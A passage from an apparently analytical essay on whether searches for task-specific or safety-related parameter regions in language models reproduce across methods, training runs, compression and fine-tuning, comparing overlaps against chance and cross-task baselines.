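Only the first of SafeLayer's two stages could be reproduced. That stage looks for the depth at which a model starts to treat harmful and ordinary requests differently, and it gave similar curves for all ten sets. The second stage is meant to pin down the exact layers. It multiplies the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The range that changes refusals most is supposed to be the safety region.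 The original evaluation code was not available, and neither keyword matching nor GPT-4 as a judge reproduced the published refusal counts. In Llama 3, the range that changed refusals most ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on which of three sets of questions was used.

### A search with unrelated data

Random subsets are a weak baseline for agreement between searches, because two searches for safety parameters will both find the parameters that every task needs, and so will a search for recipe-writing parameters. A better baseline for the overlap between two searches for the same capability is the overlap between searches for different capabilities.

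Sets found for different tasks can overlap far more than random sets do. For random sets holding 10% of a model's components, the formula gives an overlap of about 0.05. Li and Subramani's sets for different tasks, which were about that size, overlapped by 0.56 on average. An overlap of 0.6 between two searches for arithmetic would therefore be about 11 times the random level but only slightly above the average for different tasks.

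The ordinary instructions in the safety study allow a similar check. Call the joint overlap *J* before the removal and *J*′ after it. The removal takes the same parts out of every region, so whatever leaves the common core leaves the union too. It follows that the share of the core that was removed is at least

(*J* − *J*′) / (*J* × (1 − *J*′))

For SafeNeuron on Llama 2, this bound is 0.46/(0.62 × 0.84), or 88%. Across the four models that Li and colleagues tested with SafeNeuron, it ranges from 82% to 88%. So a search unrelated to safety also found at least four-fifths of the neurons that all ten safety searches found. The bounds for the two weight scores are lower, at 39% and 66%, but chance would give only 1%, because the ordinary-task set contains 1% of the weights.

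The remaining parameters still overlap far more than random sets would, and some may be specific to safety. I would not put much weight on them yet, because a single search with ordinary instructions will miss some generally important parameters, just as any single search for safety misses some of its targets. The SNIP and Wanda searches also used refusals as the answers, so weights that help to write "I cannot" would recur for that reason alone. A more demanding control would use questions that a model has to decline for harmless reasons, such as lacking the information.

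Altering the data can also show what a search responds to. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares the neurons a search finds for each language in normal text with those it finds after shuffling the words. The two sets overlap heavily, so the selection is repeatable but mostly does not depend on word order.

Agreement also depends on the size of the units. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports five searches, with different seeds, for the parts of a protein model that detect repeated sequences. The searches found 180 attention heads in total, and 149 of them (83%) appeared in at least four searches. They found 9,461 neurons, but only 3,394 (36%) appeared in at least four. A claim about heads can therefore be repeatable even if a claim about individual neurons in the same model is not.

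### Where reinforcement learning changes weights

Training runs can be compared in the same way as searches. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning visibly changes only a minority of weights, and they also asked whether different runs change the same ones. They reported the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. The chance level for this share is the fraction of the model's weights that the other run changed. The table converts their figures to Jaccard overlap.

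| What differed between the two runs | Weights changed in each run | Overlap | Chance | Common pool that would explain the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 61% of the model |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 39% |

Each row is one pair of runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but all three overlaps are two to three times the chance level. The second understates the agreement between its runs because one run changed far fewer weights than the other, which limits the Jaccard overlap to at most 0.40. The run that changed fewer weights shared 67% of them with the other run.

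Mukherjee and colleagues read this as a sign of a partly transferable subnetwork in the original model. The last column suggests a looser pattern. It gives the size of the pool from which two runs would have to draw at random to overlap as much as they did, which is between 39% and 61% of the model. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Real training surely doesn't draw at random from a sharply defined pool, but a mild preference for about half of the weights is enough to explain the overlap, without a small set that every run finds.

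Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of preference in five published models, all trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 depending on the weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes were concentrated in certain rows of the query, key and value matrices and certain columns of the output matrices, forming stripes that appeared early in training and stayed in place.

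These stripes appeared in runs with different tasks, so the task can't explain them. Zhu and colleagues attribute them to the structure of the original model's weights. When they rotated the weights without changing the model's outputs, the overlap effect disappeared. The stripes' locations therefore depend on how the model's computation is laid out in individual weights, not on what the model can do. Rounding probably adds to the effect, because it hides small updates to large weights in every run.

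Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* compares the directions of the updates in pairs of models, layer by layer. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning moved along shared main directions, but models trained by reinforcement learning did not.

None of this conflicts with the success of random masks in reinforcement learning. The overlap figures describe which weights training changes when it can update all of them. The mask experiments show which subsets are enough for training to succeed when nearly all weights are frozen. Training can tend to change certain weights without having to change them to succeed. Random masks also include a proportionate share of those weights.

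### After compression

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, and many then train it further. A region located in the original model is useful afterwards only if it is still the right place to intervene.

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this for programming in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their score multiplies each weight by its gradient, as SNIP does. They took the weights with the highest scores on code, up to 1% of the total, and dropped those that also scored highly on Wikipedia articles. When the cut-off was 0.5%, setting the selected weights to zero reduced accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, to 0% in all three models. In the largest model, accuracy had been 62.8%, and removing other weights, matched for size and for the matrices they came from, left it at 59.8%.

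They then made seven changed versions of each model. They made three by rounding the weights to four bits with different methods, three by deleting 30% of the weights, and one by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning on 500 general instructions. In each version, they both removed the old region and reran the search.

Removing the old region still reduced HumanEval accuracy to zero or nearly zero in almost all of the 21 versions, while at least 61% of the score remained in the matched controls. But the new searches recovered only 22% to 73% of the old region (median about 60%), compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different text samples recovered at least 92.7%, so sampling noise explains little of the difference.

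Rounding weights to four bits involves no training, so there is no reason to expect it to move a skill to different parameters. The old region still had an effect after rounding, which suggests that the skill did not move. The ranking changed, probably because gradients are sensitive to small changes throughout the network. The low overlaps in the safety searches also leave open the possibility that all ten regions are effective places to intervene, because Li and colleagues measured only whether the regions overlapped, not whether removing each one had the same effect.

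Kum and colleagues also removed three groups of weights separately: those shared by the old and new regions, those only in the old region, and those only in the new one. The table gives HumanEval accuracy for three of the versions, with the size of each group in millions of weights.

| Version | Nothing removed | In both regions | Only in the old region | Only in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
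| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned by Wanda | 63.4% | 0.0% (16.4) | 47.0% (7.3) | 45.1% (6.9) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rounded by GPTQ | 48.8% | 0.6% (4.2) | 18.9% (6.1) | 33.5% (5.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, smallest weights deleted | 53.0% | 22.6% (5.3) | 13.4% (18.4) | 6.1% (14.9) |

The weights that both searches found did the most damage in 20 of the 21 versions, including six in which they were the smallest group. The one exception, in the last row, is the version where the two regions overlapped least. Repeating a search and keeping only the weights that recur therefore looks like a sensible way to narrow down a region, though in most versions those weights alone were not enough to bring accuracy to zero.

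The region is not specific to programming. In the unchanged 8-billion-parameter model, removing it also cut GSM8K accuracy from 81.5% to 18.0%, while removing the matched control cut it to 74.5%. Subtracting the weights that matter for Wikipedia articles evidently left weights in the region that matter for careful reasoning in general. Each result comes from a single run.

### After training on the task itself

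Fine-tuning on a task might move the relevant parts more than compression does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during ten passes through the training data. They repeatedly searched for each task's circuit, treating every weight matrix of an attention head or neuron block as one component. They measured movement by estimating how much each connection between components affects the output, then adding up the absolute changes in those effects since fine-tuning began.

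The circuits changed throughout training, even for examples that the model had answered correctly from the start. Attention components changed more than neuron blocks. On a task of continuing a repeated phrase, the distances in the paper's units were 1.65 for attention components and 0.84 for neuron blocks. On a task about facts, they were 1.15 and 0.46.

Some of this movement may be noise in the search. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found in the same model from two different data samples. For the repeated-phrase task, the rankings of connections correlated at 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for neuron blocks. For the factual task, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.95. So two searches of an unchanged model agreed least on the parts that seemed to move most. The study would need the distance between two such circuits as a baseline, similar to the repeated search that Kum and colleagues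 ran on an unchanged model. The distances are also sums over connections, so they may be larger for attention partly because it has more components.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the original circuit is a good guide to what to train. They trained only the 800 components in the circuit and compared this with training 800 random components in the same proportions of attention and neuron blocks. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, and the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for circuits and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random sets.

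Chen and colleagues explain the tie by saying that the important components change during training, so the search finds the ones that matter now, while training needs the ones that will matter later. In support, they identified the circuit in a fully trained model, returned to the model as it was before training, and trained only those components, which worked better on arithmetic. But this explanation is unnecessary if most sets of 800 components can learn the task, as random subsets often can.

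They expected the circuit to be a better guide for factual knowledge, since the selected neuron blocks change less between searches. After unlearning hazardous biology, the model still answered 26.4% of the questions correctly when they trained the circuit and 28.4% when they trained random components. Accuracy on the task it was meant to keep was 45.7% and 44.1% respectively. Both differences favour the circuit but are small. For unlearning the repeated-phrase task, training the circuit and training random components gave results within one point of each other on both measures.

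The two studies of changing models don't contradict each other. Kum and colleagues changed their models lightly and never trained them on code, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the task whose circuit they were tracking. They also tested different things. Chen and colleagues did not report removing the original circuit after training. Doing so would show whether the model had stopped relying on that circuit for the task or the search had only begun to rank other components higher.
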